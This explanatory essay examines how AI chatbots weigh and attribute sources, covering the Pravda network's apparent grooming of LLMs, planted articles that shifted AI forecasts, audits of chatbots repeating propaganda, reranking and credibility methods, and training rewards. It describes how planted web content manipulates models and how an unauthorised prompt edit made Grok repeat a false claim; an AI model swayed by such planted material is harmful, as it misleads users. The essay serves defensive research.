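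Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Britain and four times each from Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, though most of those cast doubt on the claim.

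All 34 answers that cited the Pravda network were responses to ten questions about obscure details, five of them taken from NewsGuard's report. They made up about 11% of the answers to those ten questions. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims cited the network. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have affected answers to every type of question, so the chatbots were probably using Pravda because no better source covered the subject. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

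Their data are good evidence of where the network has influence, but weaker evidence of its purpose. On a widely covered subject, Pravda's pages would lose out to Reuters and the BBC whether or not anyone had written them for chatbots. A deliberate campaign would therefore show the same pattern, succeeding where there is little other coverage. Alyukov and colleagues answer that such a campaign would concentrate on obscure topics, while Pravda copies everything. But mass copying takes little effort, and a network that publishes millions of articles will cover some obscure topics without choosing them.

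Other evidence also suggests intent. Riddle Russia reports that the sites are heavily optimised for search engines and that Viginum, a French agency that tracks foreign interference online, documented that links to them were systematically inserted into Wikipedia. Lawfare attributes some failures to accident and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. I think NewsGuard is probably right about the aim, and Alyukov and colleagues about how the material gets into answers. In either case, a browsing model should treat a claim as unconfirmed if only one network of sites reports it.

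Some developers have acted on the warning. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed Pravda's web addresses from its training data. This prevents the model from training on those pages, but a model that searches the web can still find the sites when it answers a question.

### What the newest audits found

NewsGuard's later figures looked worse. The Decoder reports that in August 2025 the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained web search, which gave them more opportunities to be wrong.

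The most recent results are better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test, run with NewsGuard, that asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

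NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines. A search engine failed if every relevant result on its first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. The tests weren't quite the same, because a search engine passed even if nine of ten relevant results repeated the falsehood.

Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Its caveat that it had found no official confirmation came too late, in the sixth paragraph.

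Another audit from July 2026, by the British think tank Demos, was less favourable. Demos asked five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that the EU has sanctioned. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52% of responses rejected the claims and 16.6% treated them as legitimate or endorsed them. Most of the rest discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Some of the models were old or small, and OpenAI said it had already retired its model in the test.

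The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found in August that several models repeated false claims before and after it published corrections. A correction therefore helps only if the model finds it and gives it enough weight.

The chatbots in these audits did much better than the forecasters that read a planted article, probably mainly because NPR and Demos asked about stories that others had already investigated, so a search could return a rebuttal. Nobody had rebutted the planted articles in the experiments. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a digital persuasion researcher at the University of Zurich, that found AI tools are wrong more often when reliable sources are scarce. A false report about the runoff is most dangerous on the day it appears, before a local newspaper has had time to check it.

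### False prices and false polls

Neither planted-article experiment tested a fake betting price or a fake poll as a separate kind of evidence. Lu and Zhang told the model that wrote their articles not to mention prediction markets or probabilities. They cite earlier work in which altered number series misled forecasting models and false headlines hurt AI trading programs, but those situations differ considerably from a chatbot reading a false price on a web page.

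The closest evidence comes from 19 of Zhang and Stadie's questions, which asked whether a price would be above a set level on a given date. The researchers expected these to be hard to move because the model can compare numbers. But once a model had read the planted article, 88% of its opposing forecasts moved. The protection came from the search, which returned the article only 5% of the time because many genuine price reports ranked above it.

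In another test, the researchers took genuine articles about share prices and changed one fact in each. The altered articles moved 32% of opposing forecasts, compared with 74% for a wholly invented article. When the forecasts were re-run with nothing planted, 17% moved. A single false detail can evidently move a forecast, but not all the changed details were figures, so the result is only a rough guide to the effect of a false number.

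The rest is inference from how one model responded to real market quotes. When Tao and colleagues showed Gemini these quotes, the gap between its forecasts and the market price shrank by about half. If a model responds the same way to false quotes, a false quote of 80 cents for A would move a 60% forecast to about 70%. The effect could be larger if the model has no forecast of its own, or smaller if the quote comes from an unfamiliar site.

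A false poll could mislead a model that interprets polls well more than one that ignores them. If the poll shows a 12-point lead, a model that does the arithmetic correctly but doesn't check who conducted the poll will assign the wrong outcome a probability close to 100%. Ignoring polls would prevent this error, but the model would then be of little use on most election questions.

A model can usually check a figure at its source, which is harder to do with an invented event, though a fake pollster can publish a release too. In Zhang and Stadie's test, abundant genuine data protected answers to the price questions. A presidential race has enough genuine polls to offer similar protection, but the runoff probably doesn't.

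## Ways to teach a model to weigh sources

Finding a poll's original release helps only if the model gives it the right weight. Developers can influence that weight through written instructions, the software that picks which pages the model reads, and training.

### Written instructions

Some instructions are in long public documents that describe how a model should behave in general. Others are in a system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation.

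*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It asks Claude to be suitably sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites, but allows it to trust a well-established programming tool unless the tool shows clear signs of a fault. This is sound advice, but Claude still has to work out which websites are unreliable and how much less to believe them.

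OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, treats web pages largely as a security problem. By default, a page returned by a search tool has no authority to instruct the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 change under which models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. This authority is different from credibility. A court ruling on postal ballots is excellent evidence of what the court decided, even though it has no authority to instruct a chatbot.

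Two other rules are more relevant to weighing sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to preserve information about a source when they pass data to an authorised tool that accepts such labels. The rule is meant to protect private data, but the same practice would keep a press release labelled as one. An August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "Why did A's opponent dodge his property tax?"

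OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the new version has five organising values, including honesty and transparency, and drops most of the detailed guidance on style. Values this broad leave a lot to the model's judgement when it weighs a poll.

xAI has written more specific rules, and they have caused more trouble. In July 2025 it changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, which now told the model to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as Fortune (2025) reported. An update two months earlier had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The July prompt also told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question, which is closer to what a fact-checker would advise.

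Grok's answers moved to the right in July, according to a *New York Times* analysis reported by The Decoder. On 8 July Grok put the number of genders at "potentially infinite". On 11 July xAI instructed it not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and its new answer dismissed the earlier one and put the number at two. xAI went back to an earlier prompt four days later. Other lines of the prompt had changed along with the rule about sources, including one about acting more independently, so it is unclear how much of the shift that rule caused.

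One of xAI's narrower rules was better. After Grok gave its surname as Hitler, xAI added a line, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, saying that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences. The rule covers only one subject, on which the web was full of jokes about Grok, and the model can still believe the same websites about anything else.

Einarsson and colleagues measured how much a list of trusted sites in a prompt changes what a model cites. Gemini 3 Pro answered their 287 questions about Iceland and the EU twice more, once with the full prompt and once without its section on choosing sources. Listed sites received 21% of citations with that section and 12% without it. The test measured only whether the model followed the list, and unlisted sites aren't necessarily bad.

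The citation format seems to have mattered more than whether the prompt listed trusted sites. The service's own system, which wrote its references as ordinary text, never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in 287 answers. In the test, the model had to return its citations as a separate list, and it cited RÚV 50 times with the trusted sites in the prompt and 50 times without them. The runs took place a few days apart, so the format may not be the whole explanation. Still, a developer who tests a prompt in one set-up can't assume it will work the same way in another.

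Prompts about how to reason also had mixed results in the earlier tests of source preferences. An instruction to ignore repetition helped only partly, while an instruction to judge by the evidence worked well on a small model.

### Adding reliability to the search ranking

A prompt can only affect what a model does with the pages it receives. Reranking changes which pages it receives. Many search systems score documents by their similarity to the question, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied that score by a weight for the type of source:

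score = similarity × reliability weight

One set of source weights, chosen by hand for health information, gave peer-reviewed research 0.95, government 0.90, established news 0.75, reports by organisations 0.70, blogs 0.50, user posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30.

Suppose a search about the runoff finds a supporter's blog repeating the campaign's claim of an eight-point lead, and a newspaper article that checks the claim. The blog matches the question more closely, but the weights rank the newspaper article first.

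| Page | Similarity | Weight | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign's claim on a supporter's blog | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Newspaper's check of the claim | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.525 |
| Campaign's release, reposted on the newspaper's site | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.675 |

The last row shows how the method fails when the software assigns weights by website. If the newspaper's site also reposts the campaign's release, the release gets the newspaper's weight and outweighs the newspaper's own reporting.

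Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula with ten queries on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. This is less impressive than it looks, because they defined relevance by topic, which a source's reliability shouldn't affect. The share probably rose because the relevant documents in this small collection tended to come from highly weighted sources.

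The misleading documents are a better test. On average, they took 1.6 of the top five places without the weights and 1.4 with them. The number fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two, and every query still had at least one misleading document in its top five. These documents were correctly labeled as AI-generated or user-generated text. When the researchers gave misleading documents the label of a better source, the method was even less effective at keeping them out.

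With the weights above, a peer-reviewed paper already outranks an AI-generated page that matches the question three times as well, so some of the pages that reach the model may be reputable but irrelevant. Larger differences between the weights could make this worse. The weights also affect only which pages are selected, so even with larger differences, a press release that makes the top five would appear in the prompt the same way as a court ruling.

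### Estimating reliability from agreement

Software can also estimate reliability from how far sources agree with one another, which saves anyone from choosing the weights by hand.

The simplest method is repeated voting. Several sources answer the same questions, and the software takes the majority answer to each. It then scores the sources by how often they agreed with the majority, gives the higher-scoring ones more votes, and counts again. RA-RAG, a system from 2024, works roughly like this. The method can work well when sources make their mistakes independently, because a wrong answer then rarely gets a majority.

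Scoring sources by how often they match the majority answer fails when sources copy each other. Suppose three websites reprint whatever candidate A's campaign sends them, and two newspapers check everything. Over ten yes-or-no questions, the campaign is right five times and the newspapers are right every time. The websites outvote the newspapers on the five questions the campaign gets wrong, so the software scores the websites at 100% and the newspapers at 50%. In the next round, each website's vote counts twice as much as a newspaper's, which makes the mistake even harder to reverse.

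Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, use the distances that an encoder finds between documents instead of votes. The method imagines an ideal document that nobody has seen, and treats each real document as the ideal one plus some error. If the errors are independent, the squared distance between two documents is, on average, the sum of their squared errors. Three documents then give three equations with three unknowns. Writing d₁₂ for the squared distance between documents 1 and 2, the solution for document 1 is:

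squared error of document 1 = ½ × (d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃)

The credibility score is 1 divided by the squared error. The next table uses invented distances to show what happens when two of the documents are near-copies of one campaign memo.

| | Three separate reports | Documents 1 and 2 copy one memo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared distance between 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Squared distance from 3 to each of the others | 5 | 5 |
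| Credibility of documents 1 and 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Credibility of document 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Copying has made the memo look ten times as credible, although the second copy adds no information. If document 3 is the newspaper's check of the claim, the method assigns it the lowest credibility.

Adila and colleagues used the scores to label each document in the prompt as low, medium or high credibility, and also to change how strongly each document's words influenced the model's internal processing. With the labels, the small model Mistral 7B improved from 43% to 50% on questions that combine facts from several pages, and from 60% to 64% on questions that people had typed into Google. Gemma 7B, another small model, fell from 27% to 23% on the first set but improved on other sets.

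In a harder test, they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one in up to 80% of the documents that contained it. As the share of altered documents rose, the distances stopped separating good documents from bad ones, partly because they mostly reflect topic. An encoder represents "A leads by eight points" and "A trails by eight points" almost identically.

Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, but they consider this rare. It may well be rare in ordinary searches, though planted articles made up most of what the strictest forecaster read in Lu and Zhang's experiment.

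A developer who wants to use agreement should therefore group pages by origin before measuring it. Including some questions with official answers would also help. In the voting example, ten certified results would have shown that the campaign was right only half the time.

### Fine-tuning on conflicting sources

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the behaviour a developer wants. In 2024, Ruotong Pan and colleagues described credibility-aware generation, an early attempt to apply fine-tuning to sources. They trained models on documents labelled for credibility, so that the models would learn to take the labels into account. Adila and colleagues object that such labels take a lot of work and are hard to produce for large collections. A model that has learned to rely on labels may also do worse when a label is wrong.

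Schuster and colleagues found a way to train a model without human labels. They had shown that the model usually preferred a government agency over a social media account when each table appeared once, but that repeating a table could reverse this preference. The model's answers without the repetition could therefore serve as the training target.

They made two copies of a model. The teacher stayed fixed and the student learned. Each training example consisted of a plain prompt, with one table from each source, and a repeated prompt, in which one of the tables appeared twice. Training reduced this quantity, known as the loss:

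loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain, student on plain) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain, student on repeated)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The term weighted 0.8 penalises the student for changing its answer because of repetition. The term weighted 0.2 stops it from drifting from its original preferences on ordinary prompts.

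Suppose the teacher gives the agency's answer a probability of 70% on the plain prompt. The student starts as an exact copy, so it also says 70%, but it falls to 40% when the social media account's table appears twice. The divergence is zero on the plain prompt and on the repeated one it is:

0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.6) = 0.18

The loss is 0.8 × 0.18, or about 0.15, and it reaches zero only when the student outputs 70% in both cases. Without the plain-prompt part, nothing would penalise a student that learned to output 95% on every plain prompt.

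Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models, on 1,500 pairs of tables about 12 invented people, places and organisations. The training sources were newspapers and named individuals. They then tested it on 361 other subjects, with government agencies and social media accounts as the sources, and added a prompt telling it to consider credibility. The table gives averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

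| Agency's rival | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for the agency without repetition, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A table with no source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| A social media account | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

Repetition lost 79% of its effect in one comparison and 78% in the other, even though the model had never seen these types of source in training. The model kept 73% of its preference for the agency over an unsourced table. The comparison between the agency and the account is a weak test of whether training preserves preferences, because this model hardly preferred the agency to begin with.

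Because the student copies the teacher, the method preserves the model's existing judgements, including mistaken ones. A model that gave press releases too much weight before training would still do so afterwards.

The training may also make the model discount independent reports that agree. Two independent witnesses to an event should count for more than one, but the experiment repeated identical tables and didn't test whether the model still responds to a second report in different words. A developer could add pairs of differently worded reports to the training set, with a higher target probability when the reports are independent. Schuster and colleagues also note that merging duplicates would have solved the problem in their simple set-up, though not in a real search, where copies are rarely exact and the sources behind them matter.

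### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Reinforcement learning can change a model's judgement. The model makes several attempts at a task, software scores each attempt, and training makes the reasoning behind the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Forecasting suits this approach because the answers eventually become known.

The reward can compare a forecast with what happened or with a market price. Suppose an event has a true chance q and the model forecasts p. Scored against the outcome, the average squared error is:

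(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last part is the same for every forecast, so a model does best on average by stating the true chance, as with any Brier score. But the luck of single outcomes evens out only over many questions.

If a model's forecast p is scored against a market price m, the error is (p − m)². This removes the luck of the outcome, but the model scores best by matching the price, including any mistakes in it. If traders overprice long shots, the model will learn to overestimate their chances.

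Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how luck in outcomes affects training, using school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, a small Qwen model was rewarded for getting close to the answer. In another, the answer was replaced at random by 100 or 0, with the answer as the percentage chance of 100, so 60 became 100 six times out of ten. The model solved about 75% of the problems after training on the real answers and about 65% after training on the random ones. It solved about 67.5%, slightly more than with the random answers, when the reward covered only the format and gave no information about the correct answer.

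Levy then trained Qwen models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. Each prompt included a news summary from a Perplexity model, and the reward was highest when the forecast matched the market price. The results below use cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident forecasts that disagree with the price.

| Model | Penalty before training | Penalty after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
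| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | 0.62 | |

The small models' forecasts ended up closer to the market price than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. This doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate or that the models could beat the market, because the forecasts were compared only with the market price. Larger Qwen models gained no lasting advantage over smaller ones, and Levy concludes that the limited information in the summaries held them all back. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models did.

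The trained models also kept relying on bad summaries. One question was whether either side would break the ceasefire between Israel and Iran by 11 July 2025. According to the summary, strikes on the day of the ceasefire had already settled the question as "yes", which was wrong. A trained model gave a probability of 100%, while the market's was 0.6%. Every prompt contained just one summary, and most summaries were presumably sound, so the models could earn good rewards by accepting whatever the summary said. A model needs training questions on which sources disagree in order to learn to check a claim.

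Levy had less success training models on outcomes. Models that trained on settled questions from Manifold and Metaculus, with access to old versions of Wikipedia articles, ended up answering 50% to every question. In October 2026 Levy added a note saying that a flaw in the training method, which Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec had identified in 2025, weakens these results.

Two forecasts show the flaw. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model tries 75% and 85%. If the event happens, the 85% forecast has the lower squared error, by 0.04. If it doesn't, the 75% forecast has the lower squared error, by 0.16. The event is four times as likely to happen as not, so the two forecasts have the same average error, as they should when each is five points off. The standard version of the method divides the differences by the spread of scores in the group, which makes them the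 same size in both cases. Because the 85% forecast has the lower error four times out of five, training then pushes the model towards overconfidence. Levy's experiments are therefore poor evidence that outcome rewards can't work.

### What each reward teaches about sources

If a model is trained on outcomes and given the sources behind each question, it can learn how often different kinds of evidence turn out to be right. It might learn, without anyone writing a rule, that independent polls predict runoffs fairly well and campaign statements hardly predict them at all.

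Learning from outcomes takes much less data for strong evidence than for weak evidence. With the runoff example's invented figures, a researcher would need data on about 24 candidates, half of them winners, to have an 80% chance of detecting that winners lead the poll more often than losers, at the usual 5% significance level. The same test for the campaign's press release would need about 390 candidates. A news site that opened last year won't have covered nearly enough races for a model to learn anything precise about it from outcomes alone.

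Rewarding a model for matching the market price gives a less noisy signal from each question than rewarding it for matching the outcome, and the developer doesn't have to wait for the result. But it teaches the model how traders respond to evidence, so it is useful only where trading is heavy enough to make the price accurate. It also gives the model no reason to question the price. To teach a model when to doubt the price of a thinly traded contract, a developer should show it the price, the volume and the spread, and reward it for matching the outcome.

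If the price is the training target, it has to be left out of the prompt, or the model can earn its reward by copying it. Levy found the exact price or something close to it in 8 of 1,024 summaries, too few to explain the results. A model won't learn to resist planted articles from either reward unless the training set contains some.

### An illustration: one claim in four forms

None of these experiments trained a model to distinguish betting odds from polls or press releases. The following training item, which uses invented figures, shows how a developer might do it. The model starts with no reason to favour either candidate, then reads one version of the claim that candidate A is winning.

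| What the model reads | Correct estimate of A's chance | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price: a busy contract on A trades at 62 cents | 62% | The price is already a probability, so it replaces the starting estimate |
| Poll: an independent pollster has A ahead | 75% | Likelihood ratio of 3 |
| Press release: the campaign says its private poll has A ahead | 53% | Likelihood ratio of 1.125 |
| Checked report: a newspaper has seen the full private poll and confirmed it with the pollster | 67% | Likelihood ratio of 2, since the poll is real but the campaign chose to show it |

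The software would score the model by the squared difference between its estimate and the correct one. In a real training set, the likelihood ratios would have to come from past races, or the model would learn the developer's guesses.

A model could do well on this item by learning to ignore press releases, so the training set also needs claims for which a press release is strong evidence. For example, if A's campaign announces a new spokesman, the model should put the probability that the campaign has appointed one close to 100%. Other items should show the press release on a newspaper's website, or follow the poll with an article about the same poll. Neither change should affect the model's estimate.

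Some training items should leave out the source label and let the model search for that information. A model trained only on labelled evidence may never learn to find out what kind of source it is reading.

### Who decides which sources rank higher

Any ranking of sources may reflect the politics of the people who wrote it, or protect established institutions from their critics. Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it, a particular problem for a public body. They also question whether judging sources is an AI company's job. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture an institution and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official account.

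Grok's history supports the objection. Its answers on political questions changed within days of new instructions about the media. In May 2025, one employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to its prompt without authorisation, and Grok repeated the claim in public before xAI intervened.

Developers who refuse to rank sources still end up favouring some of them. A search system that scores text only by its similarity to the question favours whoever publishes the most matching text, and repetition increases that advantage. Telling a model to assume that the media are biased also ranks sources.

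One approach is to track each source's accuracy separately for each subject. In a 1951 experiment, American readers found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. A ranking that always put newspapers above individuals would have wrongly put *Pravda* first. With separate records, a small site that covers the city council accurately can outrank a national newspaper on the runoff but count for little on foreign policy.

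New sources need a fair start. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave unknown sources a weight of 0.35, less than the 0.40 they gave to posts by users, so a new local newspaper that the software didn't recognise would rank below an anonymous comment. A developer could instead treat a new outlet as though it had already got 7 out of 10 claims right. If 19 of its next 20 claims check out, its estimated accuracy is:

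(7 + 19) ÷ (10 + 20) = 87%

After 200 claims from a source, 190 of them correct, its estimated accuracy is 94% and the starting assumption hardly matters. But the system has to read a source before it can correct its estimate for that source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also tried adjusting the weights after each query, using the correct answers as feedback. The weight for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995 in ten queries, while blogs, which never reached the top five, stayed at 0.50. To keep early estimates from becoming fixed, a system should occasionally open pages that it would normally rank too low to read.

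Another reply is to publish the criteria. xAI, now called SpaceXAI on its page on the software site GitHub, keeps Grok's prompts in a public repository there, so outsiders could see exactly which line had changed in July 2025. Publishing a rule gives people something specific to object to, even though it doesn't make the rule fair. It reveals less about preferences that come from training, because nobody can read those off a list.

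Einarsson and colleagues suggest having an independent body label sources, or letting users choose which sites a search may use before they ask a question. User choice takes the decision away from the company, but someone who picks only sites that support one side will probably get an answer that favours that side. A model could respect the user's choice and still mention that the evidence came from one side.

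Scoring sources against outcomes is the most convincing reply where it is possible. A certified election result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the newspapers that covered the race, and a new outlet that is repeatedly right will gain weight at the expense of a famous one that is repeatedly wrong. But many disputes can't be resolved by an outcome. Pollsters can be scored against the runoff result, but that result won't settle whether the court's ruling on postal ballots was fair. Someone also has to choose the questions, and a set drawn from busy betting markets will contain far more about elections and sport than about the treatment of prisoners.

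The objection is much stronger against a trust score for each publisher than against rules for each kind of evidence. A rule that discounts campaign press releases applies equally to A and to A's opponent. A developer can test whether the model follows it equally by swapping the candidates' names and parties in every training item and checking that the estimates swap too. If a release from one party moves the model's estimate further than the same release from the other, and past races give no reason for the difference, the model has a political bias that the developer needs to fix.

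## How an answer should present each kind of evidence

A model trained to make accurate estimates can still mislead readers by how it words its answer. It might correctly put candidate A's chance of winning at 62% but write that A is "on course to win", or credit a newspaper with a figure that came from A's campaign. Readers could catch these mistakes by opening the sources, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The answer itself should therefore include the facts a reader needs to judge each piece of evidence.

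### The minimum for each kind

| Evidence | What the answer should state | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market price | Platform, time, trading volume and settlement rule | An old price for a slightly different event looks current |
| Poll | Pollster, sponsor, interview dates, sample and margin of error | A campaign's own poll looks independent, or a near-tie looks like a clear lead |
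| Press release | The name of the organisation, with "says" | A claim looks like an established fact |
| News report | The outlet that did the reporting, and how it knows | A copy looks like a second report |

The time of a betting price matters because a single news story can sharply change the price. In Vincent's example, Polymarket gave Eric Swalwell a 64% chance of winning the race for governor of California until the *San Francisco Chronicle* published an investigation. A chatbot that repeated the 64% a day later without saying when it was recorded would have misinformed its user, even though it copied the figure correctly.

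The answer should also make clear that a price comes from bettors. Google News briefly listed Polymarket's betting pages as news in April 2026. Vincent notes that CNN's Harry Enten presents Kalshi's odds simply as a party's "chance" of holding the House. Writing "Traders put A's chance at 62%" adds only a few words and shows readers whose estimate it is.

An answer has to attribute every claim it takes from a press release to the organization that issued it. When asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Microsoft's Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had disputed it. This example comes from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In another of the guide's examples, Copilot credited an Imperial College London researcher's finding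 about forest fires to the German broadcaster ZDF, which had only reported it.

Finding the original publisher can take some care. In May 2026 Bloomberg published *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*. The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran the same story under the headline *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, and credited Bloomberg with a single word at the end of the text. A system that split the page into passages could easily lose that word and then cite Bloomberg and The Star as separate sources for the same reporting.

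### Two answers to one question

Suppose a user asks whether candidate A will win the runoff. The two answers below use invented names and figures and draw on the same pages.

A bad answer:

> Candidate A is on course to win the runoff. A leads in both polls and betting markets, with 51% and 62%, and recent polling shows the lead growing to eight points. According to the *Courier*, A has momentum.

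A good answer:

> Candidate A is a modest favourite but could easily lose. At 3 pm today, A's contract on the Civic Exchange traded at 62 cents, which implies about a 62% chance of winning. The contract pays out if the election office certifies A as the winner, and people traded $180,000 of it in the past day. Harbour Polling, working for a local radio station, interviewed 1,000 likely voters on 2–4 December and found A ahead by 51% to 48%, with a margin of error of about six points on that lead. Traders have probably seen this poll, so it adds little information beyond the price. A's campaign says its private polling shows an eight-point lead, but it has not published the poll. The *Courier*, citing the court's written ruling, reports that officials must count several thousand disputed postal ballots. The ruling came out this morning, after the poll but before the latest trades.

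Every statement in the bad answer has some basis in the pages. The "recent polling" is the campaign's private poll, and the line about momentum comes from a campaign statement on the *Courier*'s website. The answer also treats 51% of voters and a 62% chance of winning as if they measured the same thing. The model may have estimated A's chance correctly at 62% before it wrote "on course to win".

The good answer is about four times as long, which is too long for someone who wants a quick reply. In one sentence, the model could say, "Traders on the Civic Exchange gave A about a 62% chance at 3 pm today, so A could easily lose." The model can leave out the campaign's claim, since it hardly affects the estimate. If it includes the claim, it has to keep the words "A's campaign says".

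### The broadcasters' audit

The most detailed check of how chatbots attribute news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries each put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant added its own opinions.

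They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. An answer could fail for lack of context or a missing link, so some of these answers may still have been accurate. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Of the answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's wording or attribution.

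Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. Its answers had significant problems 76% of the time, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants. Counting only significant sourcing problems, the figure for those three is about 18%.

The wording of the questions may have contributed to Gemini's result. Each question began with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases like "according to" to attribute information to the broadcaster in ways that were wrong or impossible to check, often with a link to someone else's page or no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suspects that the request led Gemini to name the broadcaster even when it hadn't used the broadcaster's reporting. Most users don't name a broadcaster in their questions, so the audit may overstate how often they would see this fault.

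The raters also worked for the organisations whose journalism the assistants were using, and the EBU is campaigning for more control over that use. The share of answers rated as having a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and the EBU says this is probably partly because raters applied the scale differently.

The answers date from May and June 2025, so they are poor evidence of how often today's chatbots fail. The share of answers that the BBC rated as having significant problems had already fallen from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting, and the best answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly. That study doesn't replace the audit, because a chatbot can pick the right option and still credit it to the wrong source.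 In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

### Forum AI's 90%

In May 2026 Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, reported on a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that used 3,136 prompts. It said that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

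AI judges graded the answers, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. The company asked former officials, economists, journalists and other experts to define a good answer, then adjusted the judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

The 90% figure combines different kinds of fault. About 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so the other 54 points, or 60% of the failures, must come from answers that had no factual error but failed because of their political lean or their sources. Whether an answer leans left or right is partly a matter of opinion, and the company's own *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* calls the selection of experts arguably the most consequential choice in such a test. A different panel could have produced a noticeably different total.

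Counting answers with at least one error also penalises long answers. If 98% of a chatbot's claims are correct and its errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with 25 claims has a 40% chance. Differences in length could therefore explain part of the gap between ChatGPT, which made errors in about 9% of all its answers, and Claude, which made errors in 41%. According to The Star, Anthropic responded by asking to review the underlying data.

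In the study, Claude had the best average score for source quality but the second-highest rate of errors. One of its answers attributed two quotations to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier, although NPR had correctly attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. An answer can cite a good source and still misreport it, so a model should check its finished answer against the pages it cites.

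The audit also found chatbots citing interested parties as if they were neutral. On a question about liberals' views of gun regulation, Claude and Grok cited Ammo.com, an online ammunition seller, while stronger answers used surveys by Pew and Gallup. The seller's figures might be accurate, but the reader should at least learn who published them.

### A Texan asks about a bet

In October 2026, Princeton researchers Prem and Kshirsagar tested whether chatbots would leave out an important fact about betting odds, which is that Texas law makes it a misdemeanour to bet on an election. The chatbots evidently had this information (*Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, 2026).

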